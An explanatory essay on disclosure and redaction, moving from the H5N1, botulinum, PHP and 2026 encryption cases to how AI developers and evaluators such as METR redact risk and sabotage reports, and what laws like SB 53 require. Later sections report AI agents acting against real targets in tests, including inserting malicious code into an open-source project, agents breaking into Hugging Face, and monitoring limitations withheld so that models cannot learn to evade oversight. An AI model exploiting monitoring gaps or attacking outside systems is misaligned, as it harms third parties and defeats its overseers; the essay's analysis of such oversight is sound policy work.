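### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had done related work, submitted his to *Nature*.

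The US government, which had helped fund the research, asked a panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to review both papers. In December the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and data that would let someone repeat the experiments, the first time it had asked for such cuts.

By then the news had already revealed a good deal. Some virologists had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread like this, since it had infected birds for years without doing so. Fouchier's talk largely settled that question, and knowing that something is possible helps anyone trying to copy it. Anyone following the story also knew which two laboratories had succeeded, and their earlier papers were public.

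The board's plan also required a way to get the full text to people with a legitimate need for it. Health officials in countries with outbreaks wanted the details so that they could watch for similar changes in wild viruses, and vaccine researchers wanted them too. No such system existed, and *Science* made its cooperation depend on the government's creating one. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, and a US agency that held the full text might have received a Freedom of Information Act request for it. Governments had also agreed in May 2011, through the World Health Organization (WHO), to share flu samples and the benefits of research on them, so countries that supplied samples could reasonably object to being shut out of the results.

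In February 2012, the WHO convened 22 experts and officials in Geneva, who preferred to publish the full papers after a delay rather than partial versions sooner. At the end of March, the advisory board read revised manuscripts and reversed its position, backing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions had made it clearer that the altered viruses were less deadly than press coverage suggested, and the board had heard new evidence about the benefits for surveillance. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome, so the vote is only modest evidence that the danger had been overstated.

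*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him the export license it insisted he needed. The details had stayed out of print for eight or nine months after the Malta talk. No misuse has come to light since, but few people could have used the papers to cause harm. The delay gave the US government time to write a policy for overseeing such research. It also let an exaggerated idea of the virus circulate for months, because outsiders had no paper to check it against.

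### A toxin without its sequence

In October 2013 *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers by Jason Barash, Stephen Arnon and others about a botulinum toxin that California's health department had found in a case of infant botulism. The researchers described the toxin as the first new type in about forty years and reported that existing antitoxins did not work well against it. They withheld its gene sequence, which researchers normally put in a public database when they publish, until someone had developed a treatment.

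Readers knew exactly what was missing, and could tell that the researchers thought the sequence was dangerous and that no good treatment existed. A would-be attacker probably gained little from this without the sequence or a sample. But outside scientists who might have checked the claim didn't have the sequence either.

The claim turned out to be largely wrong. US government scientists published the bacterium's draft genome, including the toxin gene, in December 2014, about 14 months after the original papers. In 2015 a team from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralized it. The California researchers had been waiting for a treatment that already existed. They acted reasonably given what they believed in 2013, but the secrecy may have prolonged the mistake.

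### When the repair points to the flaw

A software maker has less choice about secrecy, because it has to give a patch to everyone who uses the program, including attackers. Anyone can compare the program before and after the patch, just as the National Security Archive compares two releases of a memo. The changed lines show where the weakness was. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated much of this work and used patches for five Microsoft programs to produce attacks on the unpatched versions.

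Programmers therefore try to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Each user then remains at risk until they install it. A leak before the fix is ready is worse, because attackers know there is something to find and users have nothing to install.

PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, had such a leak in October 2026. Security researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP during audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and its maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites.

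By October 26, within five days of the fixes, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Website owners may have prevented it by updating quickly or restricting access, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit on a large scale. The clearest harm was to people who couldn't use the restricted sites, though the early warning may also have protected those sites.

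### The encryption warning of December 2026

In the most recent case, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some newer encryption standards. The papers posed no immediate threat to existing encryption, but they happened to follow two weeks of rumors, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the main older methods of encryption (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

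Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed different discoveries, which "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use." The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat." But the NSA separately urged the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. None of the agencies identified the companies, the affected methods or the form of the attack.

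On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had nothing to do with the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

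Experts had begun to fill the gap within hours of the first warning. In published guidance, the NSA had also told operators to look for encryption methods outside its approved lists. Its examples included every elliptic curve except two large ones. (Elliptic curves are the basis of the other main family of older methods.) The NSA did not include RSA among the examples, and it suggested larger versions of RSA as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that the widely used 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum attack would not be a significant threat without progress in building quantum computers, and the agencies had not mentioned any such progress.

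The NSA left RSA alone in its advisory. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin reasoned that if RSA is still acceptable, the AI systems have probably made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem RSA seems to depend on. An attacker could use the same inference to avoid wasting effort.

These readings face a good objection. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each kind, so a method's absence from the approved list does not mean it is insecure. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance does not describe any of the listed methods as broken or weakened, and that none of them had approval for national security systems anyway. If the NSA drew up its lists before the discovery, they can't reveal anything about it, just as a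 database's refusals reveal nothing about its secret numbers if the rule for refusing ignores those numbers. Only changes to the guidance could reveal something new. Valsorda found that the NSA now accepted a combination of old and new methods that it had previously advised against, but this is better evidence of haste than of which method is weak.

Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, was more cautious. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies urging organisations to speed*, he listed three possibilities: a new attack on the underlying mathematics, a more efficient quantum attack, or better error correction for quantum computers. He thought no public information favored any of them. But the official statements he cited did not include the detailed guidance Valsorda had analyzed. Two days later, the joint statement from Anthropic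 and OpenAI made error correction an unlikely explanation.

In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) made the same inference as Valsorda, then added that a reliable source had told him one of the 256-bit curves was broken. He stressed that cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the weakness against a real system. The source is anonymous, and the two companies have not named any method. If the source is right, outsiders identified the target in about a day, although the attack was still secret on December 6.

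Other readers drew different conclusions. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Anyone who followed his advice strictly would have avoided the NSA's stopgap. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade that costs more than a planned one and takes important systems down. Investors reacted too. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, had hit a two-year low.

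The US standards agency revealed much less. NIST (2026) named no older methods and told organizations to speed up the whole transition, starting with their most critical systems. This is close to pooling, because the advice would be the same whichever older method was weak. It is also less useful to an engineer who can replace only one system this week. The NSA's guidance distinguished between methods, which helped such engineers more but also gave outsiders something to interpret.

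The companies' actions were also informative. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which learned of the discovery through classified channels, kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Its chief technology officer did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. An outsider might give more weight to the companies' expensive decision than to anyone's reassurances, although the companies also have reputations to protect and may find it easier to switch than a whole country.

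### What the delays achieved

| Case | What the announcement gave away | How long the rest stayed secret | Who gained and who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu | That it was possible, and who had done it | Eight or nine months | Policymakers gained time; health officials had to wait |
| Botulinum toxin | That the sequence seemed dangerous and untreatable | About 14 months | No clear gain; the correction may have come later |
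| PHP | That serious flaws existed, and then where they were | Five days at most after the fixes | Some sites took precautions; their users lost access |
| Encryption | That AI could find the weakness, and perhaps which method it affects | Attack still secret on December 6, 2026 | Defenders gained time to switch; confusion and a possible market loss |

The delay was most useful when defenders could act during it. Website owners could restrict access and install a fix, and organizations can replace their encryption. The botulinum researchers were waiting for a treatment but had no date for it and no plan for getting it, and the bird flu board was relying on a channel that nobody had built. Delay can also help an attacker. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so any message sent before weak encryption is replaced may eventually be exposed.

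Knowing that a finding exists is most useful to readers who can easily reproduce it. Learning that bird flu can spread in a new way is of little use without a laboratory. But two companies found the encryption weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third with a comparable model could find them too, especially now that it knows they exist. Schneier reports that OpenAI has told its researchers to stop working on cryptography, and he expects this to help for only a few months, until open models catch up. Many findings in AI audit reports are also easy to reproduce with the same model.

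In both biological cases, the hazard looked smaller once outsiders could read the details. This might suggest that people who withhold findings tend to exaggerate them, but two cases are far too few to show that. All four cases are also famous because the public found out that something was missing, so this comparison leaves out any laboratory that withheld a dangerous detail without anyone noticing.

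## What do AI developers and evaluators withhold today?

AI developers now routinely publish safety reports with details removed. Anthropic's practice is unusually well documented because the company has written down its redaction rule and let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read redacted passages. Most of the redactions that outsiders know about protect trade secrets or the company's defenses, and few seem to hide what a model can do. Some of the most important missing evidence was left out without a redaction mark.

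### Anthropic's rule

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, gives legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as examples of reasons to redact a risk report. Legal compliance covers contracts as well as laws, so a developer can create its own legal reason to redact by signing a confidentiality agreement with a customer. Anthropic must disclose each redaction. It aims to explain each one but is not required to, and it warns that many explanations will be "very high-level".

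Anthropic makes several versions of each report. At least 200 employees receive the complete text, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic may redact any outside reviewer's copy only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights.

A large internal audience makes it harder to hide something merely embarrassing, since any of the 200 people can object that the public version is misleading. It also makes leaks more likely. If each person independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the text in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18%.

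Employees' objections can matter because a report may need an outside review if it is "significantly redacted", meaning researchers can't judge its conclusions from the public version. But Anthropic must complete a review only if the report also covers a model that could replace its research staff, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. So a report could omit everything important about a model's skill with biological weapons and still not need a review.

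In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this level. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review even so, but according to The Next Web, the trust had not asked for one for that month's report.

### What METR found behind the bars

Anthropic first tried this kind of review in 2025, on a pilot report about whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage. It asked METR to assess four things about the redactions:

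- their general nature and scope
- whether METR agreed with the public reasons for them
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any of them were material to METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic's policy now lists the same four criteria.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions in Anthropic's report as fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how one model differed from the next, and the status of its internal research. METR publicly confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred. From this attestation, readers learn that nothing was cut from the rest of the text, which they could not learn from black bars alone.

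METR considered only a few of the redactions material to its assessment. They concerned how much Opus 4 had improved on an earlier model and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but recommended a summary. In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which measures how much computation a model would have needed if algorithms had not improved. Anthropic withheld the number, but readers learned what kind of evidence METR had seen.

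METR read five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labeled four of them as intellectual property and one as public safety. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR mostly accepted these labels, but it found that one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It also thought "public safety and operational security" would be a better label for the fifth.

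The second correction matters because a reader who sees "public safety" might imagine instructions for a weapon, when the redaction at least partly protects the company's own operations. METR's label is less misleading, but an attacker can also learn from it that the passage concerns Anthropic's security. The four commercial redactions do little to disguise the fifth, because each one has its own label.

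METR judged that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. The passages did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

METR also asked more than two dozen questions in private. For example, it had objected that Anthropic did not analyze why Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse AI safety research. Anthropic privately shared some information about the cause, and METR dropped the objection. Readers of the review know that a satisfactory explanation exists, but not what it is. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published such answers, so its verdict on the redactions covers only the five marked passages.

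METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report, one of the version it received on February 11, 2026 and one of a revised version from March 3. The second review lists the nine issues it drops, two of them significant. Readers can compare the reviews to see which criticisms led Anthropic to change its report, though in other cases comparing versions can expose careless redactions.

Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto its publication. In the end, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between two models. Anthropic would have struggled to veto the review secretly, because it had let METR announce that one was under way and people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants to limit companies' control over future reviews to redactions.

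### Evidence with no bar

In May 2026, METR published a review of the chapter in Anthropic's February risk report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in this chapter, but much of the supporting evidence was not public. Anthropic had put some of it in a separate document, which included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

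The survey of 16 employees was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR had seen the questions and knew that the lowest estimate a participant could choose was "<50% chance", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

METR also learned that one participant had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR dropped the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

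METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use. It considered the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. The wording of a few survey questions therefore mattered more to METR's assessment than anything behind the five bars in the sabotage report, yet no mark showed readers that the questions were missing.

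The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a report leaves out. A developer can avoid redacting evidence by putting it in another document, and Anthropic's promise to disclose each redaction doesn't cover text that was never in the report. Anthropic does not seem to have used the supplement to escape scrutiny, since it gave the supplement to METR, which found the public summaries generally consistent with it. But METR did not review whether the public should have seen the supplement.

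### Reading the gaps in a risk report

The February report has visible redactions elsewhere. One appendix is titled only "[Appendix redacted]", and Anthropic gives public safety as the reason in a footnote. It gives the same reason for a cut in its description of one of ten security controls that protect model weights. The footnote rules out a purely commercial reason for hiding the appendix, but "public safety" could equally refer to biology or computer security.

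The document also has gaps that are probably accidental. The table of contents skips section 4.5.2.8. One passage refers to an Appendix 7.12 on the security of model weights, but the appendices end at 7.9 and the subject is in 7.8. Anthropic may have removed some sections without marking the cuts, or it may have renumbered them while editing. Renumbering is more likely, because Anthropic promises to mark every redaction. METR could have settled the question with an attestation like the one it gave for the 2025 pilot, but its May review covered only one chapter.

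In its next risk report, published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic volunteered a good deal of information, including the existence of an internal model called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that this model appeared more powerful than Anthropic's best released one.

The new report again lists ten security controls. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. This is a form of pooling. A reader with no other information should give each control a 60% chance of having a caveat, and there are 210 possible sets of six. The February mark, by contrast, pointed to a single control, and anyone who has both reports can still see which one.

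### The missing incident

Anthropic also redacted one incident from the August report completely. The public knows that the incident was important from a 24-minute review by an instance of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for anything that the draft got wrong, left out or redacted without good reason. According to The Next Web, Claude described the section it reviewed as largely faithful but wrote that the redacted incident was among the most informative about model alignment (whether a model's behavior matches what its makers intend). Claude also wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

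Anthropic published the review and called its criticisms fair, but kept the incident redacted. It added that two other criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

The missing text soon became part of the public debate about the report. The Next Web listed the incident among three things that would settle its doubts. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that the 186-page report was modestly good news because Anthropic had disclosed so many embarrassing failures. He added that this held only if the redacted failures did not change the picture much, and noted that the missing incident might be worse than those in the report.

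Milgrom's skeptical buyer would assume the worst about the missing incident, but an incident can be informative without being bad. The model may have behaved better than the researchers expected, or failed in a way that revealed how it worked. If the incident was milder than readers imagine, publishing a general description of it would help Anthropic as well as the public.

Claude's comment probably gave attackers very little, because it revealed that the incident was important but not which task, tool or method was involved. A statement like this mainly helps honest readers, who learn that their information about the company's models is incomplete and can ask for more detail.

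The comment's reliability is harder to judge. Claude's review opens by disclosing a conflict of interest, since Claude was assessing its own maker's account of Claude models. A model trained by a company may be biased toward that company, which makes its criticism more credible than its praise. But Claude may not have been told every reason for the redaction, such as a contract or a continuing investigation. An outside reviewer could check whether a safe summary was possible.

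### Hiding text from AI systems

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, some limitations of the company's internal monitoring appear only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Anthropic is presumably worried that a model could learn about them and use them to avoid oversight.

Developers can also publish a document with a canary string, a unique code that helps others find the document and filter it out of training data. METR put one at the end of its March review. But this filtering can fail. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic admitting that it accidentally trained models on transcripts it had meant to exclude. People had copied some of the transcripts before the canary strings existed, and Anthropic had misconfigured its filters for several generations of models without anyone noticing. A canary string also doesn't stop a model from finding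 a page through a search tool.

Withholding the text is therefore more reliable if the details would help a model evade its overseers. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important limitations, and they did not mention the ones Anthropic had withheld. This is a sensible way to check a redaction, and the result is mildly encouraging. But a model with a reason to hide its suspicions might not answer honestly, and a later model may guess better.

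Withholding text also keeps it from outside researchers who might suggest improvements. A developer could reduce this problem by sharing the details privately with a few reviewers, as Anthropic's policy on outside review would require.

### Four companies in one report

In early 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave each company a private report and published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers all four. The companies could decide which parts of their nonpublic evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026). METR was therefore more independent than when Anthropic could veto its reviews.

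METR wrote that, except where explicitly noted in its report, none of the companies had additional redacted information that was important to the report's conclusions. Unlike five labeled bars, this one-sentence summary doesn't reveal the number, location or length of the redactions.

The sentence also limits what a company can hide by refusing to release evidence. If the evidence is important to METR's conclusions, METR has to say that something is missing. But readers must trust METR's judgment of what is important. The sentence covers only METR's conclusions, and a researcher with a different question might need something METR considered minor.

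Covering several companies in one report can also hide which company a finding is about. Suppose a report says that one of four companies had a problem, without naming it. A reader with no other information should give each company a 25% chance of having had the problem. If two of them truthfully announce that they did not have it, the chance for each of the others rises to 50%, and a third denial identifies the fourth company. To prevent this, the evaluator would need all four to agree in advance not to comment.

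A joint report also needs a rule for companies that withdraw. If the evaluator announces a withdrawal, readers may suspect that the company had a bad result. If companies can leave silently, readers won't see the problem, and the remaining companies may make the industry look better than it is. Announcing the list of participants before the work starts would prevent silent exits but might discourage some companies from joining.

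### Other developers and government institutes

The Next Web wrote in August that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about failures in their own safeguards, so Anthropic gets more criticism for its omissions partly because it shows readers where some of them are. A company that publishes a shorter report with no redactions may be withholding more.

Before reviewing Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming assumptions that METR expected to rely on. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. It had used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. Publishing the questions lets outsiders see what the evaluator checked and notice anything it forgot to ask. A question written for one company could reveal a suspicion about that company, and using a standard list for every developer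 would avoid this.

When OpenAI, Anthropic and US officials disclosed the encryption weaknesses of 2026, they announced the danger but kept the attack secret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, revealed more about an incident in its own tests in July 2026. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, after removing their normal safeguards and giving them internet access. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the institute reported 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The institute also described the most serious one, an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source software project.

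The institute named the models, counted the actions and outlined an attack, whereas Anthropic redacted its own incident completely. The two cases may not be comparable. The institute's incident affected outsiders, and the people the models had targeted had a strong claim to know about it. The incident probably left traces on the public internet, so secrecy would have protected less. A government institute also has less commercial reason to protect a model's reputation, though it depends on developers for access.

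### How many of the redactions hide hazards?

The known redactions in Anthropic's reports show what the company has withheld and why:

| Report | What outsiders know is missing | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage pilot, 2025 | Details about training, differences between models and internal research | Misuse risk or commercial sensitivity |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | Five passages | Intellectual property for four, public safety for one |
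| Risk report, February 2026 | At least an appendix and part of the description of a security control | Public safety for both |
| Risk report, August 2026 | An incident, caveats on six security controls and some limitations of monitoring | For monitoring, to keep the details out of search indexes and training data |

In the Opus 4.6 report, which has the clearest count, four of the five redactions were made for commercial reasons. The later risk reports have more redactions for safety or security, partly because Anthropic describes its defenses in them at length. The safety redactions whose subject is publicly known usually concern how the company protects or monitors its models. No published description identifies a redaction of a hazardous capability detail, such as a dangerous task and the method testers used to get a model to do it. Outsiders can't tell whether the missing appendix contains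 one.

Developers may still have many such details to hide but leave them out of the first draft, so that there is nothing to redact later. A report can give a model's score on a test of dangerous biology without the questions or the model's answers, and few readers would expect a black bar in their place. McCaslin and colleagues complain that reports leave out details about test methods. Some of these omissions probably protect the public, while others save the company effort or embarrassment.

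Outside reviewers could help readers tell these apart, but only if they look beyond the marked passages. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published its private answers or the material in the supplement. An evaluator with access to the underlying tests could state whether the report omits any result that would change its conclusions, including any that were never in the draft. Such a review would require much more access and time than checking five redactions.

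## What do AI laws and reporting standards require a report to say about its gaps?

When Anthropic marks a cut and gives a brief reason, it is following its own policy, but it also has to comply with a California law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a report when it releases a new model. If the company's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework, and its reports must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. (Catastrophic risk roughly means that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.)

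### California's redaction clause

SB 53 lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The list does not include avoiding embarrassment or protecting personal privacy, though Anthropic's policy mentions privacy. A developer that wants to hide someone's name would therefore have to point to a law that requires it.

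The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in any published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the redacted information for five years.

The legislature evidently saw that explaining a redaction can reveal what was redacted. If a report hides a weakness in the software that monitors a company's coding agents, "Cybersecurity: a gap in our monitoring of coding agents" would be a good description of the redaction, but it would also show an attacker where to look. The qualifier lets the developer write only "cybersecurity".

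This resembles Judge Wright's standard in the *Glomar Explorer* case, except that a court there could also read the CIA's secret evidence. SB 53 does not require a developer to show the hidden text to anyone. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation and could presumably demand the retained text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to be suspicious. An employee might supply that reason, since SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they reasonably believe the developer has broken the law and tell the attorney general.

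The clause does not say where the description must appear. A developer could perhaps list its redactions at the end of the report, grouped by reason, without marking where each one was made. An adversary would learn less from such a list than from black bars in the text, but a researcher could not tell which conclusions rested on redacted evidence. Read literally, the qualifier might even let a developer say nothing about a redaction if admitting it exists would do harm.

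A bigger weakness is that SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments. A developer that leaves a detail out of a summary has arguably redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to describe what it left out. Some of the most important evidence missing from Anthropic's reports had no redaction mark either. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that omitted an alarming result from its summary and called the model safe could break the law, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

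Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the office, usually within 15 days. The California Legislature exempted these documents from the state's public records law, so state records requests won't produce copies with different redactions. However, officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, whose staff would apply federal disclosure rules.

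From 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about these incidents. Because so few companies train models this large, the totals may not conceal much. If the office counts three incidents and companies have announced two, anyone who reads the report can tell that one remains secret. The office must leave out anything that would compromise public safety or a developer's cybersecurity. The law does not specify whether officials should consider what readers could work out by combining the report with other sources.

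### New York, Europe and the new audit laws

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 let developers publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions". State officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Lawmakers have since amended the act to follow SB 53 closely, so developers should face much the same rules in New York and California once it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

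The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI distinguishes more sharply between what the regulator sees and what the public sees. Companies that sign it give their model reports to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce a large-scale risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective.

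A summary has no visible redactions, so it gives an adversary few clues about what was withheld, but honest readers can't see what is missing either. They have to rely on the AI Office to read the full report and object if the summary is misleading.

Lawmakers are also requiring more outside checks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that the EU code calls for independent external evaluators and that Illinois's SB 315 makes large developers hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations. The other requires a public agency to set up a registry of auditors by 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out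 the audits it covers, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Because SB 53's redaction clause is part of state law, auditors may end up checking redactions too.

### Attestation in place of details

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for reports on chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Because this scoring could push developers to publish something dangerous, STREAM also lets them earn the points while omitting sensitive information. To do so, they must confirm in the report that they gave the information to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party must provide an attestation about it.

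McCaslin and colleagues give three examples of hazardous information: how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to carry out critical parts of an attack, and details about specific pathogens that are not widely known. They expect such information to appear in sample questions and answers, methods for bypassing safeguards, and accounts of elicitation. Developers may also use attestations for hazards that the standard does not flag.

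Attestation works well for elicitation, because researchers mainly want to know whether the testers tried hard enough, and someone who has seen the methods can tell them without describing those methods. Attestation works poorly when researchers need the details to repeat the test. If an attestation appears only when a developer has withheld something, it also signals a redaction, and a narrow attestation points to the subject of the withheld material.

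The standard's invented sample texts show how easily a report can reveal sensitive details. In one, a redacted test question refers to a "redacted pathogen", while the answer refers to a "redacted viral pathogen". A reader who compares the two labels learns that the pathogen is a virus. Another sample describes the style of prompt that produced the model's best score, then adds that the extra correct answers were concentrated in the two most concerning topics. An adversary reading a real report like this would know which style of prompt to try and which topics to try it on.

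Two other samples together reveal that one condition for a higher risk rating has a threshold of four out of 12 scenarios. In the first, the developer has tested the model on 12 threat scenarios that it considers too hazardous to describe. In the second, it lists five conditions and says a model will get a higher risk rating if it meets at least three. One condition is that the model causes a major increase in the threat in at least four of the scenarios tested internally.

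Suppose the published results show that the model met exactly two of the other four conditions. If the developer announces the higher rating, the model must have met the third condition in the hidden scenarios, so it made at least four of the 12 much more dangerous. Otherwise, the number is at most three. Readers can work out this unpublished result from the rule and the rating. Still, publishing the rule makes it harder for the developer to move the threshold after seeing the results, which is a good reason to publish it.

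The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers avoid part of this problem. If developers never publish a certain kind of detail, readers can't infer anything about a particular model from its absence. But some of the Forum's exceptions depend on the result, so a reader who knows the exceptions may treat a report that doesn't name the model as a warning.

### Two proposals from 2026

Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redactions were material to their conclusions.

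This would go beyond current practice. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. They add that METR's report on four companies left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

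The more specific a statement about material redactions is, the more it reveals. Suppose a report has ten redactions, two of which hide serious hazards, and the evaluators label three as material, including those two. Each labeled redaction then has a two in three chance of hiding a serious hazard, up from one in five. If the evaluators say only that some of the ten affect their conclusions, an adversary still has to consider all ten. Honest readers lose some detail, but they still learn to be cautious about the conclusions. The proposal does not specify which kind of statement evaluators should make.

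The evaluators' reports would also list recommendations that the developer had not yet addressed. This would put useful pressure on the developer, but it could also show attackers which weaknesses remain unfixed. Even if the evaluators described each item vaguely, readers could see which ones were missing from the next report and infer roughly when the developer fixed them. After three years, readers would have 12 reports and could compare 66 pairs of them.

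Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. The clause might make companies more willing to take part, but readers who knew about a review and never saw its results would probably suspect serious problems. Charnock and colleagues favor guaranteeing that developers cannot block publication.

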